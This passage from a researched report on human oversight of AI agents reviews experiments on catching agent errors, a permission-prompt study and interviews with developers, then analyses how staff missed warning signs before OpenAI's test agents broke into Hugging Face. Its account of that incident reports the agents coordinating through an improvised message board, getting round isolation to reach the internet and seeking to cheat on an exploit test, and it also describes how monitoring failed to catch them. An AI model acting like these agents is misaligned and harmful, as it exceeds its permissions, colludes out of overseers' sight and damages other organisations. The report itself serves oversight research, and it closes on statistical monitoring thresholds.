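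The researchers then asked 36 people to each complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, its code contained a defect that the check did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing it in. The instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functionality.

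In one task, the program had to add up the charges on members' accounts, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they succeeded, so their confidence was a poor indicator of whether the code was sound.

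Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also reviewed each piece of work before handing it in, which made them more like approvers than standby overseers, who may have no set point at which they are expected to look.

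### Where the checks went wrong

Participants made at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general extra checks and missed the defect | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
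| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after testing a relevant requirement | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. Most had checked something, such as the supplied example, or had asked the agent to check its own code. One participant asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. This can work, but if the agent has misunderstood a requirement, its tests may repeat the mistake.

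People who tested a particular requirement fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 31 for those who didn't. Testing the requirement probably helps less than this difference suggests, because better programmers are more likely both to think of the test and to fix what they find. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

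Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. But finding a defect creates more work, so this doesn't prove that spending longer helps people find one. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished successful from unsuccessful checking.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, began to suspect traps and checked more thoroughly. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but Mackworth's watchers also did better when a loudspeaker told them what they had missed. Standby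 overseers seldom get such feedback.

### How long does a warning last?

Standby overseers may go months without a visible failure, so it matters how long each failure keeps them alert. In this experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single correct task seemed to undo the effect of the visible failure, which would fit the 1993 experiment in which people neglected a computer that performed consistently.

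However, the group that had a correct task in between included only six people. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same set of three tasks. If the warning had merely worn off, the group of six should have returned to about 39%, but they fixed 9%, so chance or something unusual about those six people probably accounts for part of the drop.

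Overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure, at 39% and 40%. This comparison is also flawed, because half of the "before" cases came in the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first. The 40% is also slightly higher than the group counts imply, since 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 make 13 of 35, or 37%. One more success would account for the difference, but if it belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles.

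### One dangerous command among many

In a much larger experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 people to do coding work in a test environment, where they had to approve an AI agent's actions. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The participants knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click "approve" from the start.

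An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so using both would have blocked 943. They might have done better if they had seen only the few commands that the classifier was unsure about.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make automatic review the default. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, and people may take more care when a mistake could delete their own work. Even so, the commands were meant to be obvious, and each one appeared on screen with a request for a decision, whereas an agent that slowly begins to overpay refunds produces no such request.

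### Shortcuts at work

Interviews with developers suggest that people also take shortcuts with their real work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the users worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into giving it instructions, agreeing on a plan with it and reviewing the result. When reviewing, many judged the work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.

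The developers tended to trust an agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know. One developer, who had not known Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Such agreement is good evidence only if the agents are unlikely to make the same mistake.

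Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is reasonable, because someone who retraces everything an agent does gains little from using it. The developers also adjusted their checks to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

But the shortcuts work better for isolated errors than for cumulative ones. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere, until the project was a "hodgepodge". Each part could pass its own tests while the whole project became harder to get working. Developers noticed this drift through signs such as an unusually long run or conversation. Those signs can reveal a struggling agent, but an agent that overpays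 refunds may work as quickly and smoothly as usual.

The interviews record what people said they did, and most of the tasks they described were small. The developers often split large jobs into pieces that an agent could finish quickly, so they had less reason to watch it. People who leave agents running for hours may supervise them differently.

### A plot that would still look right

In the biology laboratory where an agent used one fruit fly to represent a whole group, Passi and Singh observed specialists whose job was to evaluate agents. These specialists had more reason than most to look for mistakes, but they too examined the outputs and logs after each run instead of watching the agents continuously.

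In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to label whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of a video. The lead researcher's first check was a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs should move alternately, so any other pattern means something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

He also described an error that this check would miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate and the plot still looks plausible, so the researcher would have to check how the labels line up with the video to find the error.

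### Do experienced users supervise better?

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of its coding agent let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure exceeds 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it.

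Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for interruptions partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, which usually requires the user to have noticed what it was doing.

Another possible reading is that experienced users check less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight, and even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Some of the rise may not reflect closer supervision. New users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while experienced users who have turned off approvals have to interrupt to do so. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks,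 which need more human input.

The length of a turn matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about 5 for a novice. If the turns of experienced and new users differed by the same amount, then over 100 turns, experienced users would interrupt 9 times in 1,200 actions (0.75 per hundred) and new users 5 times in 500 (1 per hundred). Experienced users would interrupt more turns but let more actions pass between interruptions. This is only an illustration, because "expert" in that study meant someone who knew the task well, not someone who had used the agent for a long time.

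Counts of interruptions can't answer the question because they don't show how many failures each group missed. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, but some of the drop could also be due to neglect.

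The programming experiment did measure missed failures. People who knew Python better were better at catching silent defects, but people with more experience of agents were not. Anthropic's study of expertise is consistent with this. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices, although Claude judged both the expertise and the success. Knowledge of the work seems to help people more than familiarity with the agent. Experienced users may well be good at dealing with trouble they can see, but there is little evidence that they are better at finding silent failures.

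### The missing experiment

These studies mostly cover single sessions and separate defects. In the programming experiment, each defect was present when the agent delivered its code and did not grow afterward.

Agents sometimes go wrong gradually. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents and found that in 56 of them the agent's behaviour had drifted over repeated interactions. In some of these, the problem appeared only in the accumulated results. But, like accident reports, a collection of incidents can't show how often overseers catch such drift early.

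Brief searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no experiment in which people oversaw an agent whose conduct gradually worsened over days, though one may exist. The closest match is Tan and colleagues' inspection study, in which the aid's reliability dropped suddenly.

There is also little direct evidence on how overseers of agents change over weeks or months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. They cite research on older automation, studies of other uses of AI such as essay writing, and developers' accounts of their own work. Their argument is plausible, but testing it would require a study that follows the same overseers over time.

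The existing experiments could make standby overseers look either better or worse than they are. Participants in the programming study had a written list of requirements and a single function to check, whereas a manager overseeing a refunds agent may have neither a list nor a set time to look. But growing overpayments leave stronger evidence every week, while a silent defect in finished code gets no easier to see. An experiment lasting several weeks could measure whether the evidence grows faster than the manager's attention fades and their idea of a normal refund shifts.

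## Why did early signs of trouble with AI agents not lead to action?

No published experiment seems to have followed overseers while an agent gradually got worse, but a similar situation arose by accident at OpenAI in 2026. Over about two months, staff saw signs several times that the company's agents were doing things they shouldn't. The agents then broke into another company. Some of the staff had evidence of the problem, unlike the programmers who never produced evidence of a silent defect.

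### From a stray note to a break-in

OpenAI was training and testing new models in isolated environments, many without internet access. Agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate. According to the company's technical report on the incident, an agent missing a file it needed left a note in a shared internal service on 12 May, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. OpenAI also found that some agents had got onto the internet by 26 May.

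Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the disallowed internet access. OpenAI doesn't say who was on this team, how they interpreted what they saw, or whom they told.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and discovered that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

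Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out the shared service. Responders investigated the next day and found that it had been under unauthorised administrator-level control. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and told the software's developer about the flaw. This was a serious response, but it treated the problem as a flaw in the service rather than a pattern in the agents' behaviour. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the response were not aware of it or of how much the agents' communication mattered.

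Testing resumed on 7 July. Within about a day agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

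On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were probably the attackers.

### How long recognition took

The table shows the number of days from each sign to 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. The last column gives the stage of intervention that failed: noticing, interpreting, deciding or acting in time.

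| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days to recognition | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Apparently nothing | Nothing | 69 | Noticing |
| Late May | Message board activity, disallowed internet access | OpenAI doesn't say | About 55 | Interpreting, or deciding |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, traced to the test and the message board | Advised against stopping the test | 23 | Deciding, perhaps because of interpreting |
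| 4–5 July | Outage, signs of an administrator-level takeover | Repaired the service, resumed testing | 16 from the outage | Interpreting |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests the same day | 1 | Acting in time |

The 69-day figure assumes that the trouble began with the first note. OpenAI's investigators later found that an agent had tried to get around its lack of internet access on 8 May, and that agents had first written a file to the shared service on 20 April. Counting from those dates gives 73 or 91 days. None of these events looked like the start of a problem at the time, and the first note only asked for a missing file.

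The failure on 19 July was much smaller than the others but still serious. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. The same delay would be a quick response to a shop's overpaid refunds, but it was long enough for these agents to do a great deal of damage.

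The agents had also moved quickly at Hugging Face, going from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Anyone who started to investigate on 11 July would have had very little time, whereas staff who saw the disallowed internet access in late May had about six weeks. As with the drifting Royal Majesty, trouble built up slowly and most of the harm came at the end, so the time to step in was when the signs still looked minor.

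Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company had more trouble acting on the signs than noticing them. After late May, it needed better detection less than it needed someone who could piece the signs together and had the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day that they should have.

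### A monitor that was not running

OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the agents earlier. Its chain-of-thought monitors automatically read the reasoning a model writes while it works and flag signs of cheating or attempts to get around restrictions. Before the incident, the monitors covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in.

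OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would have been valuable, given how fast the agents moved afterwards, but it would still have come around six weeks after staff first saw the problem. OpenAI gives no estimate of what monitoring would have caught in May or June.

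The estimate is probably optimistic, for two reasons. OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, and then judged them on the same incident. A known failure is easier to catch than a new one, which may look different. The estimate also doesn't account for what people do after they are paged. On 27 June an alert reached the right people, who traced it to the right test but let the test continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

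The purpose of the test may have made the June alert harder to judge. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. An intrusion stands out against ordinary work in most of a company's network, but during a hacking test agents are supposed to attack things, so staff have to judge whether they are attacking the right ones. In signal detection theory's terms, failure and normal behaviour overlap more, which lowers even an attentive person's sensitivity. This is a plausible reason for the decision on 27 June, but OpenAI has not said what the on-call staff were thinking.

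### What outsiders could check

OpenAI brought in the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms much of the account of what the agents did. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The two timelines for 8 July are also consistent. OpenAI dates the first message after the rebuild to 16:01 UTC, while METR dates the main message board to that evening and mentions a smaller one about five hours earlier.

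The account of what OpenAI's staff saw, and when, rests almost entirely on OpenAI's word, because METR did not check it. OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the first note and the team that noticed something in late May. The period includes the alert on 27 June and the outage, but OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims. OpenAI had some reason to present itself well, though it disclosed several facts that make it look bad.

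*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises the limits on the investigation. Three investigators had six days on site to study more than a thousand long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems. They also had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. Jackson and Ford's main objection is that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Platformer adds that the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters was also out of scope, and that OpenAI has published little about it.

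METR's investigators take a kinder view of OpenAI and describe it as forthcoming. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. A cooperative company can still leave out the questions that matter most here. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review root-cause investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

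The largest gap in the evidence is the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI published essentially none of it. Research on other organisations and emergencies can suggest why people who notice a problem don't act on it, but without that reasoning nobody can be sure which explanation applies to OpenAI.

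### The smoke-filled room

In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, male students at Columbia University were filling in a questionnaire in a waiting room when smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. Latané and Darley wanted to know whether the students would report the smoke. They ended each trial six minutes after someone noticed it, when it was thick enough to obscure vision. They published the results in 1968 as *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*.

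Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke, most of them within two minutes of noticing it. Ten others waited with two people secretly working for the researchers, who ignored the smoke. Only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, waved the smoke away and carried on with the questionnaire.

In a third version, all three people in the room were real participants. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as someone waiting alone, at least one person would have been expected to report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%).

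Being with others also slowed people down at the first stage, noticing the smoke. Among those who waited alone, 63% noticed it within five seconds, compared with 26% of those who waited with others, perhaps because people avoid looking around a room full of strangers. But everyone noticed it eventually. Those who did nothing said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire and thought it might be, for instance, steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley argued that each person looked at the others to see how worried to be, saw calm faces, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But each person was hiding their own uncertainty, so their calm faces were little evidence that the room was safe.

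The smoke experiment involved small groups of strangers and lasted minutes. People are also more likely to act when the danger is obvious. In a 2020 paper, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. The smoke experiment is most relevant to ambiguous signs, such as those at OpenAI.

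Some of what happened at OpenAI fits this explanation. Several groups saw part of the problem, but none stopped the tests until 19 July. Anyone who knew that another team had looked into the message board and let the agents continue could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the board was harmless. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run, which suggests that responsibility was unclear before.

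But the explanation holds only if people knew how others had reacted, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they did. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board, so their colleagues' indifference to it could not have calmed them.

### Getting used to trouble

Normalisation of deviance occurs when people in an organisation come to accept a departure from what they once thought safe because they have repeatedly seen it happen without disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

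Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had damaged one. They analysed the damage, decided that the ring had enough margin to be safe, and kept flying. When more damage appeared on later flights, they analysed that too and came to see it as acceptable. A joint finally failed on an unusually cold morning.

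Vaughan argued that engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. The warnings were also weak or mixed, or came so often that they seemed routine. The manager whose sense of a normal refund rises with the overpayments goes through a similar process, but at NASA a whole organisation revised its idea of normal, in writing and after careful analysis.

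At OpenAI, the decision on 27 June looks most like this. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating, and staff investigated but let them continue. Each day without visible harm could then make the behaviour seem more acceptable. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone reasoned this way, or whether the responders knew that another team had seen something similar a month earlier. If they didn't know, they couldn't already have been used to the behaviour when they made the decision.

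The idea that staff had come to accept the agents' behaviour fits their response to the outage less well. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and reported a flaw to its developer. They saw the takeover as a serious problem and thought they had fixed it.

Another part of Vaughan's account explains this better. She used "structural secrecy" to describe how the division of work in a large organisation keeps information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. One team at OpenAI saw the message board in late May, responders found it again on 27 June, and the leaders in charge on 5 July still didn't know about it. Each group may have judged its own piece of evidence sensibly. The published facts support this explanation best, because OpenAI confirms that people who needed to know about the message board did not.

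Vaughan also described how pressure to keep launching had become part of the way people at NASA worked. There is some evidence of pressure at OpenAI. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article carried by Business Standard and The Straits Times, reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the break-in. They were worried that the newest models were not being properly monitored during testing. According to the article, executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees had identified the gap in monitoring, and the executives had the authority to close it, so this was a failure to decide. It doesn't prove that the on-call staff in June felt the same pressure.

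People are also less likely to report an uncertain sign of trouble if they expect to suffer for it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three say the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak up. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to the incident or to their dealings with METR. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals came too late to explain what staff did in May or June, but they could affect whether the next person who sees something odd reports it.

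### A shop that lost about $200

Doing nothing is sometimes the right response to an agent that is going wrong. In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Claude run the small office shop mentioned at the start of this report. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and messaged customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop began with about $1,000, and a little over a month later it was worth just under $800.

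Claude lost the money largely through many small decisions. It let customers talk it into discount codes, gave some things away, and set prices without checking costs. But a good part of the loss came from one bad idea. The steepest fall came after it bought the metal cubes, which it sold below cost.

People noticed and understood what was going wrong. One employee asked Claude why it offered a discount to Anthropic staff when they made up nearly all of its customers. Claude agreed this was a problem and announced it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. OpenAI's fix in July did not last either. In both cases, people had a reason to think the problem was solved, and they could have found out otherwise only by continuing to check.

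Anthropic let the shop carry on because it wanted to see how Claude would do. This was sensible because the shop had little to lose and its net worth showed the combined effect of all Claude's choices. At the average rate of loss, each extra week cost about $40. OpenAI's staff had no such running total and no comparable limit on what could go wrong. One week after they opened a security incident over the outage, their agents had administrator-level access to another company's systems.

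## What should an intervention threshold measure, and where should it be set?

Anthropic could tolerate losses at Claude's shop because the shop's net worth reflected the combined effect of every decision. Most overseers have only rules about single events, and a slow failure may never break any of them.

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. This rule doesn't limit the total loss, because the agent could pay any number of refunds. Adding a cap of 300 refunds a day would still allow losses of up to $30,000 a day. Lowering the $100 limit until the possible total was tolerable would send most ordinary refunds to a person for approval.

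A limit on the daily total has the same weakness over a longer period, because the agent can stay slightly below it every day. The retailer needs a total that carries over from one day to the next. This total should grow only when the agent does worse than usual, because every agent makes some mistakes, and a sum of all overpayments would keep growing even if the agent were performing normally.

### The cumulative sum chart

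The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a total of this kind. It is the rule that Gai's students seemed to follow, applied here to each day's departure from a written baseline that stays put:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with a signal when Sₜ > h

The departure, x, is measured in standard deviations of the normal daily variation. As before, S is the running total, k is the allowance and h is the limit.

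*Statistical Process Control*, a university course (Bourazas, 2026), recommends the allowance that Gai used, which is half the shift one wants to catch. If the agent normally overpays by $400 a day and the retailer wants to catch a rise to $500, the allowance is $50. A day at $450 is equally likely whether or not the rise has happened, so it isn't evidence either way. Days above $450 should raise the total, and days below it should lower the total. No other chart with the same rate of false alarms catches that particular shift sooner on average.

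Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of observations before a signal. This should be long when nothing is wrong, because any signal would be a false alarm, and short after a real change. The statistics software maker JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* compares a cumulative sum chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) with a rule that signals when a single observation lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline. The table applies these run lengths to an agent whose daily overpayments have a standard deviation of $100, and calculates losses by multiplying the run length by the rise in daily overpayments.

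| Lasting rise in daily overpayment | Days to signal, three-deviation limit | Loss by then | Days to signal, cumulative sum chart | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | False alarm | 465 | False alarm |
| $50 (0.5 deviations) | 155 | $7,750 | 38 | $1,900 |
| $100 (1 deviation) | 44 | $4,400 | 10.4 | $1,040 |
| $200 (2 deviations) | 6.3 | $1,260 | 4.0 | $800 |
| $300 (3 deviations) | 2 | $600 | 2.6 | $770 |

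With the three-deviation limit, the smallest of these rises does the most damage because it lasts the longest. The chart reduces that loss by about three quarters. It also gives fewer false alarms, so the retailer gets an earlier warning without extra interruptions.

The simple limit detects large rises slightly faster, so in 1982 Lucas proposed running both together, which Bourazas notes is common practice. The retailer should keep its $100 limit on single refunds and add a chart for the total.

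These are averages, and individual run lengths vary widely. SigmaXL, another software company, simulated a chart with an average of about 370 observations between false alarms and found a median of 255. A false alarm in the first few months doesn't prove that someone set the chart up badly.

### The refunds agent, day by day

A slow failure usually grows instead of jumping to a new level. Suppose the agent normally overpays by $400 a day, then starts to drift and overpays by $410 on the first day, $420 on the second, and so on. The retailer has a daily limit of $700, three standard deviations above normal, and a cumulative sum chart with an allowance of $50 and a limit of $500. These are the same settings as before, in dollars. The table leaves out random variation.

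| Day | Overpayment that day | Excess since onset | Chart total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $450 | $150 | $0 |
| 10 | $500 | $550 | $150 |
| 14 | $540 | $1,050 | $450 |
| 15 | $550 | $1,200 | $550, signal |
| 30 | $700, daily limit reached | $4,650 | |

The chart signals on day 15, after $1,200 of excess. The daily limit doesn't trigger until day 30, when the excess is almost four times as large.

The example exaggerates the difference between the limit and the chart because it leaves out random variation. On day 20, the agent's overpayment would average $600, so a random increase of $100 would be enough to reach the $700 limit. If the daily variation follows a bell curve, the limit catches this drift after about 18 days on average and the chart after about 13. The average excess is a little under $2,000 with the limit and about $1,000 with the chart. The chart roughly halves the loss, which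 is a worthwhile gain but smaller than the example suggests.

The false-alarm comparison also needs adjusting, because JMP's figures are for charts that detect changes in both directions, while this retailer cares only about rises. Checking only for rises halves the false alarms, so the chart would produce one about every 930 days and the $700 limit would produce one about every 740 days.

When the chart signals, staff will want to know when the trouble began so that they can recover the money. The usual estimate, according to Bourazas, is the first observation after the total was last at zero. In this example that is day 6, though the drift began on day 1, because the early excess was smaller than the allowance and did not add to the total. Staff who reopen old refunds should therefore go back further than the estimated date.

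### Where to set the limit

SAS, another statistics software company, lists three ways to choose k and h: by desired run lengths, error probabilities, or cost. Run lengths are a convenient starting point for overseers because they show how often someone will investigate a false alarm and how long a real failure will continue.

Bourazas gives an approximation for the average time between false alarms on a chart that watches for rises, with k and h in standard deviations:

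ARL₀ ≈ [exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / (2k²)

A small change in h has a large effect on false alarms, because h is inside the exponential, but only a modest effect on detection. The table shows the formula's results for the refunds agent with an allowance of $50.

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a lasting $100 rise |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 119 days | 6 days |
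| $400 | 338 days | 8 days |
| $500 | 938 days | 10 days |
| $600 | 2,573 days | 12 days |

Each $100 added to the limit makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and delays detection by about two days. A retailer whose staff already ignore alarms should therefore consider a higher limit, but a lower one makes sense where two more days of failure would be very expensive.

The time people take to respond matters as much as the limit. In the drift example without random variation, the excess is $1,200 when the chart signals on day 15. If staff take a week to stop the agent, it reaches $2,530. Lowering the limit to $300 would bring the signal forward by two days but cause a false alarm every four months. Getting staff to act in two days instead of seven would save more money and add no false alarms. An organisation should decide how much harm it can accept by the time the agent stops, subtract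 the harm that will accumulate while people respond, and set the limit so that the chart signals before harm reaches the remaining amount.

### What the agent's normal record can hide

These run lengths assume that the retailer knows the agent's normal performance exactly. In practice the retailer has to estimate it, and a few weeks of normal records are too few to predict the run lengths precisely. With a standard deviation of $100, an average taken over thirty days is typically about $18 off. If the baseline is $18 too low, every ordinary day looks slightly bad, and the time between false alarms falls from about 940 days to about 230. If it is $18 too high, false alarms become very rare but real failures take longer to detect.

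The run lengths also assume that one day's figure does not help predict the next. A faulty batch of kettles could break this assumption by producing awkward refund claims all week. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to give one false alarm in every 200 observations gives one about every 38 observations if each departure tends to carry over half of the previous one.

The usual remedy is to predict each day's figure from the previous day's and chart the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but weakens the signal. If each prediction carries over half of the previous day's departure from the baseline, a lasting $100 rise appears as an error of only $50 after the first day, because the prediction already includes the other half. Tests of the corrected chart should therefore measure how quickly it catches a planted drift as well as how rarely it gives false alarms.

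Legitimate change is harder to handle, because no statistic can show whether a change is acceptable. Refunds rise after Christmas, and a new return policy can raise them permanently. The retailer can allow for predictable changes by comparing each day with what it would expect from that day's number and type of refunds. Surgeons' results need the same kind of adjustment. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, a study of heart surgery in the *BMJ*, argues that a chart of deaths has to account for the procedure and the patient's condition. Otherwise, a surgeon who accepts sicker patients can appear to have got worse.

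When the business has changed, someone has to set a new baseline. Anyone who chooses it after the chart has signalled will be tempted to explain the signal away. It is safer to write down the expected effect of a policy change before making it, then investigate anything larger. The retailer should also keep comparing current performance with the original baseline. Otherwise, four increases of $50, each with a sensible explanation, could raise accepted overpayments from $400 to $600 a day without producing a signal.

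### Choosing what to count

The refunds example has so far assumed that someone knows each day's overpayment, which is the hardest part. The payment system records what the agent paid, but a person or another system has to check the receipt, the returned goods and the policy to determine what it should have paid. The retailer could have staff check 20 randomly chosen refunds every day and estimate the day's total overpayment from them. The estimate would vary more than the true figure, so the chart would need a higher limit in dollars and would take longer to signal.

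*Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources* compares ways of allocating a fixed amount of checking to detect lasting shifts, brief shifts and steady drifts. It concludes that, overall, it is best to take observations one at a time and use a cumulative sum chart or a similar chart that gives recent observations more weight. For the retailer, this suggests spreading the checks out instead of saving them for one large audit at the end of the month.

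Some figures arrive late. If the checks take ten days, the chart won't signal a drift in day 15's figures until day 25, when the excess will have grown from $1,200 to $3,250. A faster but less direct measure, such as the share of claims the agent approves, could give an earlier warning. But it can also change for good reasons, or stay steady while the agent overpays on each claim. The retailer could use the faster measure to decide when to investigate, then use the checks to find out what happened.

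The measure the retailer charts should come from a source other than the agent. It should not be the figure the agent is trying to improve, such as the number of complaints.

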